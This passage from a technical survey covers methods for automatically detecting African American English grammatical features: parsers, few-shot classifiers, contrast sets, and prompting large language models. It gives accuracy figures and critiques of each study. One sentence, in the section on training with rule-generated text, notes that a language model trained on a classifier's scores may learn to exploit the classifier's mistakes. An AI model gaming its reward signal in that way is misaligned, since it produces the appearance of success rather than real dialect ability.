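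To adapt a tagger to the dialect, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2016), in *Learning a POS tagger for AAVE-like language*, took one trained on general tweets and added examples partly labelled using online dictionaries, including Urban Dictionary. The adapted tagger reached 83.0% accuracy on tweets from the south-eastern United States, compared with 61.4% for the Stanford tagger and 80.0% for the ARK tagger. Most of the gain came from words missing from the training data. Deas and colleagues (2023) still warned that standard taggers might do worse on AAE. They said they knew of no tagger made for it, although they cite the 2016 paper.

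A dependency parser goes further than a tagger by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "she is tall", it should mark "she" as the subject of "tall" and attach "is" to "tall" as the copula. "She tall" has only the subject link. A rule can therefore look for a subject linked to an adjective or noun that has no form of "be" attached. If the parser's links are correct, this rule can find "my brother wild" and "I know she tall", which the patterns in the first table miss.

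The parsers were often wrong. In the 2016 study, Blodgett and colleagues checked the grammatical links around the main word in each of 200 tweets. A parser called SyntaxNet recovered 64.0% of these links in tweets linked to African American neighbourhoods and 80.4% in tweets linked to white ones. Stanford's CoreNLP parser recovered 50.0% and 71.0%, respectively.

Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018), in *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, labelled every grammatical link between words in 250 tweets of each variety. Their baseline parser got 43.0% of links right in the African-American English tweets and 57.0% in the mainstream ones. Replacing its tagger with the ARK tagger changed the scores to 50.2% and 56.1%, which narrowed the gap from 14.0 points to 5.9. Across the nine set-ups they tried, the gap ranged from 5.9 to 15.7 points.

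They also counted how often the parser handled zero copula correctly. The baseline linked the subject to the correct word in 24 of 44 cases, and the version with the ARK tagger did so in 31. In "He claim he in love llh", for example, the parser attached the second "he" to "llh", an internet abbreviation, instead of "love". A rule that relied on these links would have started with a correct one in 55% of cases with the baseline and 70% with the ARK tagger, and it could then have added errors of its own.

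Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor then tried to train the parser to handle zero copulas. They deleted copulas from standard training sentences, made other AAE and Twitter-style changes, and added information about words learned from millions of tweets. Overall accuracy on the African American group's tweets rose to 59.9%, but the parser handled only 30 of the 44 zero copulas correctly, one fewer than with the ARK tagger alone.

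## Training a classifier on few examples

A programmer who can't write a good rule for detecting a feature can instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled sentences, called training data, which properties go with the feature. Classifiers often learn from thousands of examples, but most AAE features are too rare for that. Researchers working on AAE have therefore looked for ways to get more out of a few examples.

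### Telling one "be" from another

Habitual "be" is spelled the same as the "be" in "he wanted to be a lawyer", "they might be in the house" and "be quiet", so a text search can't tell them apart. In *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, Santiago, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to do this. Their data from the CORAAL interviews had 5,133 labelled instances of "be", of which 477 (9%) were habitual. They balanced the two groups before training the classifiers so that they wouldn't label every "be" non-habitual.

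They began with a filter of seven rules that use the part-of-speech tags of the words around "be" to discard uses that are very unlikely to be habitual. One rule discards any "be" that follows a modal verb, an adjective or "to", which covers "might be" and "wanted to be". Another discards any "be" that follows an adjective and a noun, which would wrongly remove the habitual "be" in Green's example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands". The filter removed 3,662 of the 4,656 non-habitual cases, but also 61 of the 477 habitual ones (13%), so a detector that applied it first could not have a recall above 0.87.

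Santiago and colleagues next used data augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering existing ones. Software replaced or inserted words near each habitual "be", choosing them from a database of synonyms and from a model of which words occur in similar contexts. Some results were nonsense, as when "We be having so much fun" became "we be have got so much fun" and "about it" became "astir it". The researchers kept these sentences and report that they made the classifiers more robust. Strange word choices mattered less because the classifiers received only counts of the parts of speech around "be", not the words themselves. But "be have got" lacks the "-ing" verb that often follows habitual "be", so this alteration removed a useful clue.

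Filtering and augmentation together produced 963 habitual and 944 non-habitual examples. Santiago and colleagues trained three standard kinds of classifier on these examples and had them vote on each new case. They had set aside 30% of the data for testing before filtering or augmenting any of it, and habitual "be" was about as rare in the test data as in the interviews. The average F1 for habitual "be" was 0.65, compared with 0.44 when the same classifiers were trained on the original data. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.65 would mean that the program missed about a third of the habitual cases and that about a third of the cases it labeled habitual were not.

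### Adding grammatical structure

Counts of nearby parts of speech do not show the grammatical relations between words, so Previlon and colleagues added this information with a dependency parser. They found four patterns in 250 labelled sentences from the Joel Buchanan Archive, then trained and tested their classifiers on CORAAL, which has different speakers.

The table shows how these patterns, and one check they added later, apply to two of their example sentences, assuming the parser analyses both correctly. An auxiliary is a helping verb such as "do" or "may".

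| Check | Suggests | "She don't be working out" | "Those barriers really may not be holding them back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary depends on "be" | not habitual | no | no |
| Another auxiliary depends on the same word as "be" | not habitual | yes ("do") | yes ("may") |
| "Be" is an auxiliary that depends on a verb | habitual | yes ("working") | yes ("holding") |
| The parser labels "be" as a main verb | habitual | no | no |
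| "Don't" comes before "be", except in a command | habitual | yes | no |

In "She don't be working out", both "do" and "be" depend on "working", so the second check is evidence against habitual "be" and the third is evidence for it. The first four checks give the same answers for the sentence about barriers, in which "be" is not habitual, so only the check for "don't" distinguishes the two sentences.

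Previlon and colleagues devised that check and four others by studying the sentences that an early version of their classifier got wrong. One of the four treats a "be" followed by an "-ing" verb as probably habitual if no auxiliary or "to" comes before it. Another treats a "be" followed by a word such as "a" or "the" as probably not habitual. These are only tendencies. In "she always be a spinster", one of their habitual examples, "be" is followed by "a". The classifier can handle such exceptions because no single check decides the outcome. It receives the result of every check as a true or false value and learns from the training data how much weight to give each one.

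They divided the CORAAL sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Each round used 465 habitual and 3,610 non-habitual examples for training, and 52 habitual and 402 non-habitual examples for testing. They tried two kinds of classifier. One was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of three simple classifiers. The other was a Transformer, a neural network of the type used in modern language models, which they trained from scratch. The table gives the average F1 for habitual "be".

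| Information given to the classifier | Ensemble | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs near "be" | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus the parts of speech of the eight nearest words | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Grammar checks | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Grammar checks, plus the parts of speech of the eight nearest words | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Words and word pairs, with augmented data | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Grammar checks, with augmented data | 0.94 | 0.95 |

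The Transformer's score of 0.01 is easy to miss in the paper's other results table, which averages the F1 of the two classes and gives the larger class more weight. The Transformer scores 0.83 there, as would a program that never answered "habitual".

The paper's abstract credits syntactic information with a gain of about 65 points over the word-based ensemble, but that figure includes the effect of augmentation. Without augmentation, the gain is 54 points, from 0.29 to 0.83. Simple part-of-speech tags, which require no knowledge of AAE, account for 37 of those points. The grammar checks add the other 17, a substantial gain from a few hand-written questions. Even 0.83 may be slightly too high, because the added checks came from mistakes on CORAAL sentences, some of which probably served as test items later as the test part rotated.

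### Why 0.95 is probably too high

The scores with augmented data do not fit the test sets that Previlon and colleagues describe. For the ensemble with grammar checks, they report an F1 of 0.94 for both habitual and non-habitual "be". With 52 habitual cases in a test set, an F1 of 0.94 allows at most about seven errors. With so few errors among 454 sentences, the F1 for the much larger non-habitual class would be about 0.99.

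The two F1 scores can be equal only if the program gets about as many habitual cases right as non-habitual ones, so the test sets must have contained similar numbers of each. The most likely explanation is that the researchers altered and added habitual sentences before dividing the data, and some of the new sentences ended up in the tests. But the evidence is indirect, and the paper states that the test sets were the same in every experiment.

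If altered sentences did enter the tests, they made the tests easier, because a real sentence could be in the training data while a near copy of it was in the test data. A filter had also removed altered sentences that did not fit the usual patterns of habitual "be", which Previlon and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced some bias.

Even without these problems, the balanced test sets would inflate the score. Suppose a program finds 95% of habitual cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a balanced test, its F1 is 0.95. On 52 habitual and 402 non-habitual sentences, it would find about 49 and wrongly flag about 20, giving a precision of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.81. That is slightly below the 0.83 the ensemble reached without augmentation. Near copies in the training data would mean the true figure is lower still.

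Augmentation may still help, as it seems to have when Santiago and colleagues split the data before augmenting it. But 0.83 is the better guide to how well the grammar-based classifier would work on real interviews.

### Learning from pairs of sentences

A detector can start by searching for the word "be" to find habitual "be", but zero copula has no such word to search for. Linguists often explain a feature like this with two sentences that differ only in whether the feature is present. In *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020) tested whether such pairs could also train a classifier, using 22 features of Indian English. One was the missing article in "chair is black", which they paired with "the chair is black". The second sentence is more useful than a random sentence without the feature because it shows a place where the speaker could have dropped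 the article but didn't. A small collection of closely matched examples is now often called a contrast set.

They wrote about five pairs per feature and used them to further train BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. BERT therefore did not have to learn English from the pairs. For the ten features with enough labelled speech for a comparison, they measured success with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random utterance with the feature higher than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Training on 113 hand-written sentences gave an average of 0.848, and training on 9,392 labelled utterances gave 0.842. Training on only as many labelled utterances as there were hand-written sentences gave 0.790.

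ROC-AUC does not reflect how rare a feature is. Demszky and colleagues found that, on a measure based on precision and recall, the pairs were less effective on average than the full set of labelled utterances. The choice of measure matters most for rare features. Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022) repeated the method on Indian English in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*. Zero copula is very rare in the recordings they used, with 71 labelled cases in about 19,000 utterances. The ROC-AUC for this feature was a respectable 0.74, but only about 3 of the 100 highest-scoring utterances contained it.

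Demszky and colleagues also used their classifiers to rank transcripts by dialect density, the number of dialect features per word. The ranking from the classifier trained on pairs had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from human labels, and the classifier trained on thousands of utterances reached 0.83. A handful of search patterns for the features with fixed wording reached 0.71, because those features were common. A few search patterns may therefore be enough for an overall density score if they cover the frequent features. They can't replace a classifier for features that consist of a missing word, although these omissions were also among the hardest features for Demszky and colleagues' classifiers to detect.

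### Letting a corpus suggest the examples

Writing good pairs takes time, and the hand-written negative sentence is usually just the standard English version. Masis and colleagues devised a faster method that also gives more varied negatives, and applied it to 17 features of AAE. They wrote five sentences containing each feature, then used a program to propose changes based on word sequences common in CORAAL.

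One of their examples for zero copula is "He on the five dollar", a shortened form of "He on the five dollar bill". The program takes each run of three words in turn, starting with "He on the". It looks in the corpus for frequent sequences of two, three or four words that are the same except for at most one word, and finds "on the", "was on the" and "He was on the". Substituting them gives "on the five dollar", "was on the five dollar" and "He was on the five dollar". The procedure usually proposes 10 to 50 new sentences for each original. A person then goes through them in random order and stops after accepting two with the feature and three without it. These are the six sentences that resulted:

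| Zero copula | No zero copula |
|---|---|
| He on the five dollar (original) | on the other five dollar |
| He on the last five | He was on the dollar |
| He on the five | on the five dollar |

Some of these examples are not good sentences in any variety of English. Masis and colleagues allow this as long as the label is clear, because the examples are meant to show what the feature requires. Two of the negatives have no subject, which teaches the classifier that zero copula needs one. A classifier trained only on pairs like "He on the five dollar bill" and "He is on the five dollar bill" might learn to flag anything without "is", including fragments such as "on the bus", which are common in conversation.

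Choosing the sentences takes 30 to 60 seconds per original, or roughly 40 to 85 minutes for the full training set of 510 sentences (17 features, five originals per feature and six sentences per original). Masis and colleagues then trained one BERT model with a separate yes-or-no output for each feature, so it can give an utterance several labels.

They ran the classifier on all 152,069 utterances in their version of CORAAL and checked the 100 highest-scoring utterances for each feature. The table shows how many of those 100 were correct for ten of the 17 features, and the average for all 17.

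| Feature | Hand-written negatives | Corpus-guided negatives | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero copula | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Habitual "be" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Third-person -s absence | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Negative concord | 100 | 96 | 77 |
| Completive "done" | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| Is/was generalisation | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Absent possessive -'s ("my grandmama house") | 30 | 71 | 88 |
| Absent plural -s ("four or five month") | 17 | 62 | 59 |
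| "Finna" ("she's finna have a baby") | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Double modal ("might could") | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Average of all 17 features | 57.9 | 67.4 | 64.9 |

Corpus-guided negatives improved the average by 9.5 points. Is/was generalisation and the absent possessive and plural endings account for about three quarters of the net gain. The other differences were mostly small, but the score fell from 50 to 30 for one feature not in the table, the extra pronoun in "I got me my own car". Combining the two kinds of negatives lowered the average in CORAAL but gave the best result, 74.4, in a collection of 1930s interviews with formerly enslaved people. These results don't make clear which training set would work better on a new collection.

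The lowest scores may reflect how rare the features are rather than a failure of the classifier. "Finna", which marks something about to happen, occurs only 35 times in these transcripts, so 35 is a perfect score. Double modals are also rare, and the 14 correct hits may be most of the examples that exist.

### Cases outside the top 100

A perfect score on the top 100 does not show how many cases the classifier missed. If 3% of the utterances contained a zero copula, there would be about 4,560 such utterances, and the top 100 would be roughly 2% of them. A classifier that recognised only the most obvious cases could score 100 and miss nearly all the others. The score also does not show how often the classifier is wrong about less certain cases, which it still has to label yes or no.

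De Timmerman and colleagues later tested the published classifier on their 100 labelled segments of CORAAL. Averaged over five features, its precision was 0.78, recall 0.70 and F1 0.73. The best language model they tried on the same segments did better. I calculated the number of flagged segments in the table from the published precision and recall.

| Feature | Segments with the feature | Segments flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall (95% confidence interval) |
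|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 (0.50 to 1.00) |
| Negative concord | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.36 to 0.93) |
| Is/was generalisation | 28 | 26 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.86) |
| Zero copula | 30 | 29 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.85) |
| Third-person -s absence | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.69) |

Zero copula and third-person -s absence both scored 100 in the top-100 check, but here the classifier missed 9 of the 30 segments with zero copula and 8 of the 14 with an absent -s. The intervals are wide, so the order of the middle three features could easily change with more data. Even so, the upper end of the interval for absent -s is only 0.69. A plausible reason for the misses is that an absent -s can occur on almost any verb, while the training set has only five original sentences for it.

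The test probably overstates the classifier's performance. The word sequences used to make its training sentences came from CORAAL, so the test material resembled its training data. Scoring whole segments also hides some cases where the classifier flagged the wrong sentence.

These errors affect the totals for some features more than others. The classifier flagged 29 segments for zero copula when the true number was 30, because its false positives nearly cancelled out the cases it missed. For absent -s, it flagged 8 when the true number was 14. Masis and colleagues used such counts to compare groups of speakers. They tried two standard methods of correcting the counts for classifier errors but found few improvements.

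A user can also lower the score at which the classifier labels an -s as absent. This would find more cases of absent -s but produce more false positives. Choosing a sensible cut-off requires a labelled sample from the texts being studied, so a classifier that needs few training examples may still need many more for testing.

### Training on text made by rules

Rewriting rules like those in *VALUE* can supply almost unlimited training data. The program that inserts a feature can also record where it is, so nobody has to label the sentences by hand. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained a classifier this way for a project on Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They used Multi-VALUE, a later system that covers many varieties of English, to convert about 148,000 sentences from standard language-understanding tests, then trained a BERT model to recognise 135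 features.

They describe its overall performance as moderate, even with that much data. It detected frequent grammatical markers reliably but was weaker on features that are rare or depend on context. More converted sentences would not necessarily solve this, because a rule can add a feature only where the original sentence has a suitable place for it. A feature that needs an unusual kind of sentence therefore stays rare even in a large collection. Rules also have trouble with features that depend on meaning. Habitual "be", for example, is correct only if an action recurs, and the original sentence may not make that clear.

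Painter and colleagues used the classifier's scores as a reward while training language models to write in each dialect. When human judges compared three training methods on one of the models, the method they found most dialectal was not the one that raised the scores most. Painter and colleagues attribute this partly to their list of features, which comes from a database of what linguists have recorded in each variety rather than what listeners notice. A model trained for a high score may also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so the result is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform on ordinary speech.

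They give no scores for individual features. Anyone who trains a similar classifier for AAE would need to test it on hand-labelled speech, because testing it on sentences converted by rules would show only whether it recognises the rules' output.

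## Asking a large language model to label features

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label grammatical features without being trained on labelled sentences. In a prompt, the user describes the feature in ordinary words and asks whether a passage contains it. This takes minutes, and the same model can look for any feature the user can describe. Accuracy varies widely with the model and the wording of the prompt. In the most recent test on AAE, the models found nearly every real case but also reported many features that weren't there.

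### Writing the prompt

De Timmerman and colleagues published prompts with the usual parts. Each one asks the model to act as a sociolinguist and gives the feature's name, a one-sentence definition and an example. The model then reads five conversational turns and answers yes or no to whether the feature appears. If it answers yes, it must also quote the words that contain the feature, or the phrase around the gap if the feature is a missing word.

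Each prompt covers only one feature, because in pilot tests models that judged all five at once confused them with one another. The researchers sent every prompt five times and took the majority answer, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Voting reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model has an 80% chance of judging a passage correctly each time, the majority of five independent votes will be correct 94% of the time, but if it has an 80% chance of making the same mistake, the majority will be wrong just as often.

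Labelling five features with five votes each takes 25 calls to the model per segment. Labelling all 16,535 turns in the 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues drew on would take about 83,000 calls.

The quotations let a person check a positive answer without rereading the whole passage. About 4% of the quotations behind false positives did not match the transcript, and most of those joined or reworded things that speakers had said. Most false positives therefore came from misjudging real speech. Quotations don't help a person find missed cases, because the models give none when they answer that a feature is absent.

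Examples in a prompt need as much care as definitions. The example of habitual "be" was "She be telling people she eight", which also contains a zero copula. The example of negative concord was "Can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you", where "wasn't" belongs to a different clause and isn't part of the negative concord. Sentences that contain only the feature in question would be safer.

### Two small models against older detectors

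Porwal and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on habitual "be" and negative concord. Their zero-shot prompt, which contained no labelled sentences, asked the model to classify each sentence in a numbered batch as, for example, "habitual be" or "non-habitual be", in one word. It didn't define the labels, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about them in training. A few-shot version added some labelled sentences.

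The table compares the models with two detectors the same group had built: the negation rule and a Transformer trained to recognise habitual "be". Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, giving more weight to the larger class.

| Detector | Negative concord, weighted F1 | Habitual "be", weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's earlier detector | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.95 | 0.67 |
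| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Both models scored lower than the older detectors on both features. Llama's zero-shot scores were close to what a program would get by giving every sentence the same answer, which is 0.41 for habitual "be" (always "no") and 0.74 for negative concord (always "yes"). Adding examples to the prompt helped both models with habitual "be" but made both worse at negative concord.

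The comparison for habitual "be" favours the trained Transformer. To balance the data, the researchers had added about 3,500 altered sentences to the habitual class, bringing it to about 3,730. More than nine in ten habitual test sentences were therefore altered, and the Transformer had probably trained on near copies of many of them. The language models had no such training, and some of the sentences they had to label were ungrammatical in any variety.

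With few-shot prompting, GPT-4o-mini over-predicted habitual "be". It found 86% of the habitual cases but also labeled 37% of the others as habitual. In the CORAAL sample where 11% of instances of "be" were habitual, those rates would give a precision of only 0.22.

The evidence for negative concord is less clear. Porwal and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, without examples, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.78. They suggest that it flagged sentences just for containing two negative words. But they also report that it correctly rejected 94% of the sentences without the feature. The paper describes 162 sentences with the feature and 36 without it, and at those rates precision would be about 0.99. The published figures instead fit 36 sentences with the feature and 162 without it, so the paper has probably swapped the two classes for this model. If so, GPT-4o-mini under-predicted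 the feature, missing about 10 real cases and flagging nothing wrongly. Either way, it made about 10 errors without examples and 40 with them, while the rule made one.

### Earlier answers and informal sentences

The models received sentences in batches, so their answer to one sentence could have affected their answer to the next. Porwal and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, estimating how the odds of a "yes" changed with each of two factors, the gold label and the share of the model's previous five answers that matched its current answer.

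In the zero-shot tests, the coefficients for matching answers on negative concord were −8.34 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.87 for Llama. On habitual "be", they were a statistically insignificant −0.21 for GPT-4o-mini and −16.52 for Llama. Porwal and colleagues interpret the negative values as the models tending to avoid repeating recent answers.

However, this method can produce a large negative coefficient even when earlier answers have no effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a random 10% of sentences. Each "yes" will match about 10% of the previous answers and each "no" about 90%, so a high match predicts a "no". If q is the share of "yes" answers and the answers are independent, the expected coefficient is 10 × ln(q / (1 − q)). The 10 is twice the number of previous answers counted.

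Llama answered "yes" to about 8.5% of the habitual "be" sentences. That rate alone would give a coefficient of about −24, so its actual coefficient of −16.52 is not good evidence of an order effect. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" about 47% of the time, which would give a coefficient of about −1.3, and its actual coefficient was also close to zero. Some of the other coefficients fit the formula less well, so earlier answers may still have had some influence.

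Porwal and colleagues also tested this more directly with Llama, using ten sentences that the model had previously got wrong. They changed the order of these sentences and, separately, the order of the labelled examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended substantially on the order of the examples but mostly not on the order of the sentences. Ten sentences are too few to settle the question, but the result is some evidence against a strong batch effect.

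Larger tests on other material suggest that batching need not reduce accuracy. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested eight models on labelling 3,962 tweets for properties such as topic and stance. Most models' accuracy stayed stable in batches of up to 100 tweets. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that individual answers can change with the rest of the batch, but average accuracy can still stay stable if those changes cancel out. Anyone who batches sentences can check for such changes by labelling a sample twice in different orders.

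Porwal and colleagues ran a second set of regressions to test whether informal sentences lead to more false positives. They marked sentences with unusual punctuation, missing subjects or run-on structure, which are common in faithful transcripts of speech. Without examples in the prompt, these properties had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's answers. With examples, the coefficient for informality was 0.96 for habitual "be" and 0.89 for negative concord. The first figure means that the odds of a "yes" were about 2.6 times as high for an informal sentence, after allowing for the gold label. The result for habitual "be" is more reliable, since the possible swap of classes could reverse the direction for negative concord.

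Porwal and colleagues also noticed that a different nonstandard form could trigger a false positive. For example, a model reported negative concord in "We was in Pentecost holiness and I wasn't allowed to smoke", which has only one negative word. Another false positive was "Because he ain't been back to finish yet". They thought they had too little evidence to measure this tendency. De Timmerman and colleagues later found similar mistakes, such as models labelling "we was" and "it was four of us" as zero copula. These examples don't establish how often the problem occurs.

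### Reasoning and false positives

De Timmerman and colleagues tested two smaller commercial models on the same 100 CORAAL segments and five features they had used to test the classifier by Masis and colleagues. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both released around April 2025. They ran Gemini with and without reasoning, a setting in which the model generates text before its final answer.

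The researchers also compared two prompts. The standard prompt contained the definition and example described above. To produce the second, they told each model that it was giving too many false positives and asked it to write itself better instructions that prioritized precision. The scores below are averages over the five features.

| Detector | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 (95% confidence interval) |
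|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with reasoning | precision | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.94) |
| Gemini with reasoning | standard | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.89) |
| Masis and colleagues' classifier | none | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.80) |
| Gemini without reasoning | precision | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.76) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | precision | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 (0.57 to 0.72) |
| Gemini without reasoning | standard | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.69) |
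| GPT-4.1 mini | standard | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.70) |

Reasoning raised Gemini's F1 by about 0.22 with either prompt. With the standard prompt, the 99% interval for the gain was 0.15 to 0.31. The precision prompt raised Gemini's F1 by about 0.07, with or without reasoning. It had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 mini's F1, but it lowered that model's recall for zero copula from 0.77 to 0.40.

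The score of 0.91 may be slightly too high. The researchers wrote the request for better instructions after the standard prompt produced many false positives on the same task, so the test results influenced the second prompt. The standard prompt's score of 0.84 doesn't have this problem and is still well above the classifier's 0.73.

The published precision and recall figures imply the following numbers of correct and wrong flags among the 100 segments. Gemini with reasoning used the precision prompt, and the other two language models used the standard one.

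| Feature | Segments with the feature | Gemini with reasoning: correct / wrong | Gemini without reasoning: correct / wrong | GPT-4.1 mini: correct / wrong | Masis and colleagues' classifier: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 12 | 11 / 0 | 12 / 4 | 12 / 12 | 11 / 1 |
| Zero copula | 30 | 30 / 14 | 26 / 32 | 23 / 29 | 21 / 8 |
| Third-person -s absence | 14 | 14 / 3 | 13 / 46 | 14 / 47 | 6 / 2 |
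| Is/was generalisation | 28 | 28 / 6 | 27 / 12 | 23 / 4 | 20 / 6 |
| Negative concord | 11 | 11 / 1 | 11 / 22 | 11 / 10 | 8 / 3 |

Without reasoning, Gemini flagged an absent -s in 59 segments and was wrong about 46 of them, a precision of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34). GPT-4.1 mini did about as badly. Reasoning helped most with this feature and with negative concord, perhaps because both require checking the grammar around a word, such as the verb's tense or the clause's boundaries. The definitions in the prompts state these conditions, but a model that answers immediately may flag text that only resembles the feature.

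Gemini with reasoning, the best model, beat the classifier only because it found more cases. Across the five features, it missed one case, while the classifier missed 29. But it made 24 false detections, slightly more than the classifier's 20, and 14 of the 24 were for zero copula.

These mistakes affect any estimate of how common zero copula is. Gemini with reasoning flagged 44 segments when the true number was 30, while the weaker classifier's total was almost right. Gemini wrongly flagged 14 of the 70 segments without a zero copula, or 20%. If it kept that rate and found every real case in a collection where only 5% of segments had the feature, only about 21% of the segments it flagged would be real cases.

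Some of the flags counted as wrong might be correct, because the gold labels came from a single linguist who could have overlooked a missing word. A second annotator could quickly check all 24 disputed flags, which would show how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from the labels.

### Why the two studies disagree

Porwal and colleagues found that language models performed worse than older detectors, while De Timmerman and colleagues found that one performed clearly better. The results conflict less than they seem to, because in the later study the models without reasoning also scored below the trained classifier, although the intervals overlap. Only Gemini with reasoning scored higher than the classifier, and Porwal and colleagues didn't test a reasoning model.

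The two studies also differed in their prompts and in the detectors they compared with language models. De Timmerman and colleagues gave a definition and asked about one segment at a time, whereas Porwal and colleagues gave only the names of the labels and sent sentences in batches. The older detectors in the earlier study had an advantage because they were tested on familiar material. Masis and colleagues' classifier had some of that advantage too, but its test segments came from real conversation.

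No experiment varied all these conditions separately. The comparison of Gemini with and without reasoning isolates one of them, and the large gain makes reasoning the best-supported part of the explanation. The effect of adding a definition is unknown because neither study tested the same model on the same sentences with and without one.

### Translating before labelling

In De Timmerman and colleagues' study, most of the best model's wrong flags were for zero copula, where there is no word to point to. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to translate an AAE sentence into MAE, list every difference between the two versions, and label each difference using a list of features. This could make zero copula easier to see, because translating "he nice" as "he is nice" supplies the missing "is".

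Finch and colleagues tested this method on 90 texts with 136 labelled features. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 91% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 86%. But the texts came from published descriptions of AAE, which usually use clear examples, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The labels covered more than 30 features, with an average of about four examples each, which is too few to show which features the method identifies well. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the models reported a feature that wasn't there.

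The prompt could encourage false positives because it states that the sentence is in AAE, though it allows an empty list when there are no features. Translation can also introduce errors. For example, "He come down here" could become "he comes down here" or "he came down here", and only the first translation reveals an absent -s.

Finch and colleagues used the method to count features in chatbot replies, which they also asked AAE speakers to rate. Claude labelled replies written by Claude and other models, so any habits common to its labelling and its writing could have affected the comparison. De Timmerman and colleagues avoided this problem by using Masis and colleagues' classifier to count features in model-written turns, although Gemini with reasoning was more accurate than the classifier on human speech.

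### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were their makers' cheaper models in 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The results for AAE therefore don't show how well current models can label its features. Tests that include 2026 models cover related tasks instead.

One such task is identifying a whole variety of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties, such as Irish and Nigerian English, in artificial conversations. Even the strongest models were right only about 70% of the time, and they often mistook other varieties for American or British English. The test did not include AAE, and a model could still recognise a particular feature of a variety it failed to name.

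In a closer comparison, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. The best, an open model called Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The majority vote of the human annotators with a background in English or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time, and only one of the 73 human annotators did better than Kimi K3.

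Hartmann also found two limits that matter for dialect work. The best model was significantly less accurate when "they" referred to one specific person, the newest use, than when it referred to a group. The models also tended to follow the written definitions even where these were inconsistent. Human annotators often departed from the definitions, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. A team that uses only a model could miss inconsistencies in its own definitions.

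Labelling "they" resembles labelling habitual "be" because both words appear in the text and the model has to determine their meaning. Finding a zero copula differs because the model must first detect that a word is missing.

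## Checking whether a detector's errors fall evenly on speakers

Researchers usually publish one precision and one recall figure for all the speakers in a test. A linguist who wants to compare men with women, or Atlanta with Rochester, needs to know whether the detector makes errors at the same rates on both groups. If the rates differ, the results can show a false difference in grammar or hide a real one.

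### Three definitions of equal treatment

Equal recall means a detector finds the same share of a feature's real instances in each group of speakers. An equal false positive rate means it wrongly flags the same share of the utterances that lack the feature in each group. Equal precision means a flag is equally likely to be correct for each group.

Which definition matters most depends on how the system is used. A linguist collecting examples to read needs high precision, because each wrong flag is an example to discard. A writing assistant meant to leave AAE grammar alone may correct features it fails to detect, so lower recall for one group means more unwanted corrections for that group. For a system that penalises people for what it flags, such as a toxicity classifier that hides posts, the false positive rate matters because it measures the share of harmless posts the system hides.

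A detector usually can't meet all three definitions at once. Suppose it has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.03 for both group A and group B, and runs on 1,000 utterances from each. The feature occurs in 10% of group A's utterances and 2% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances with the feature | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 27 | about 29 |
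| All flags | 107 | about 45 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Recall and the false positive rate are equal for both groups, but a flag is correct three times in four for group A and about one time in three for group B. Group A also uses the feature five times as often as group B, but the detector flags it only 2.4 times as often in group A.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The odds that a flag is correct are:

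precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

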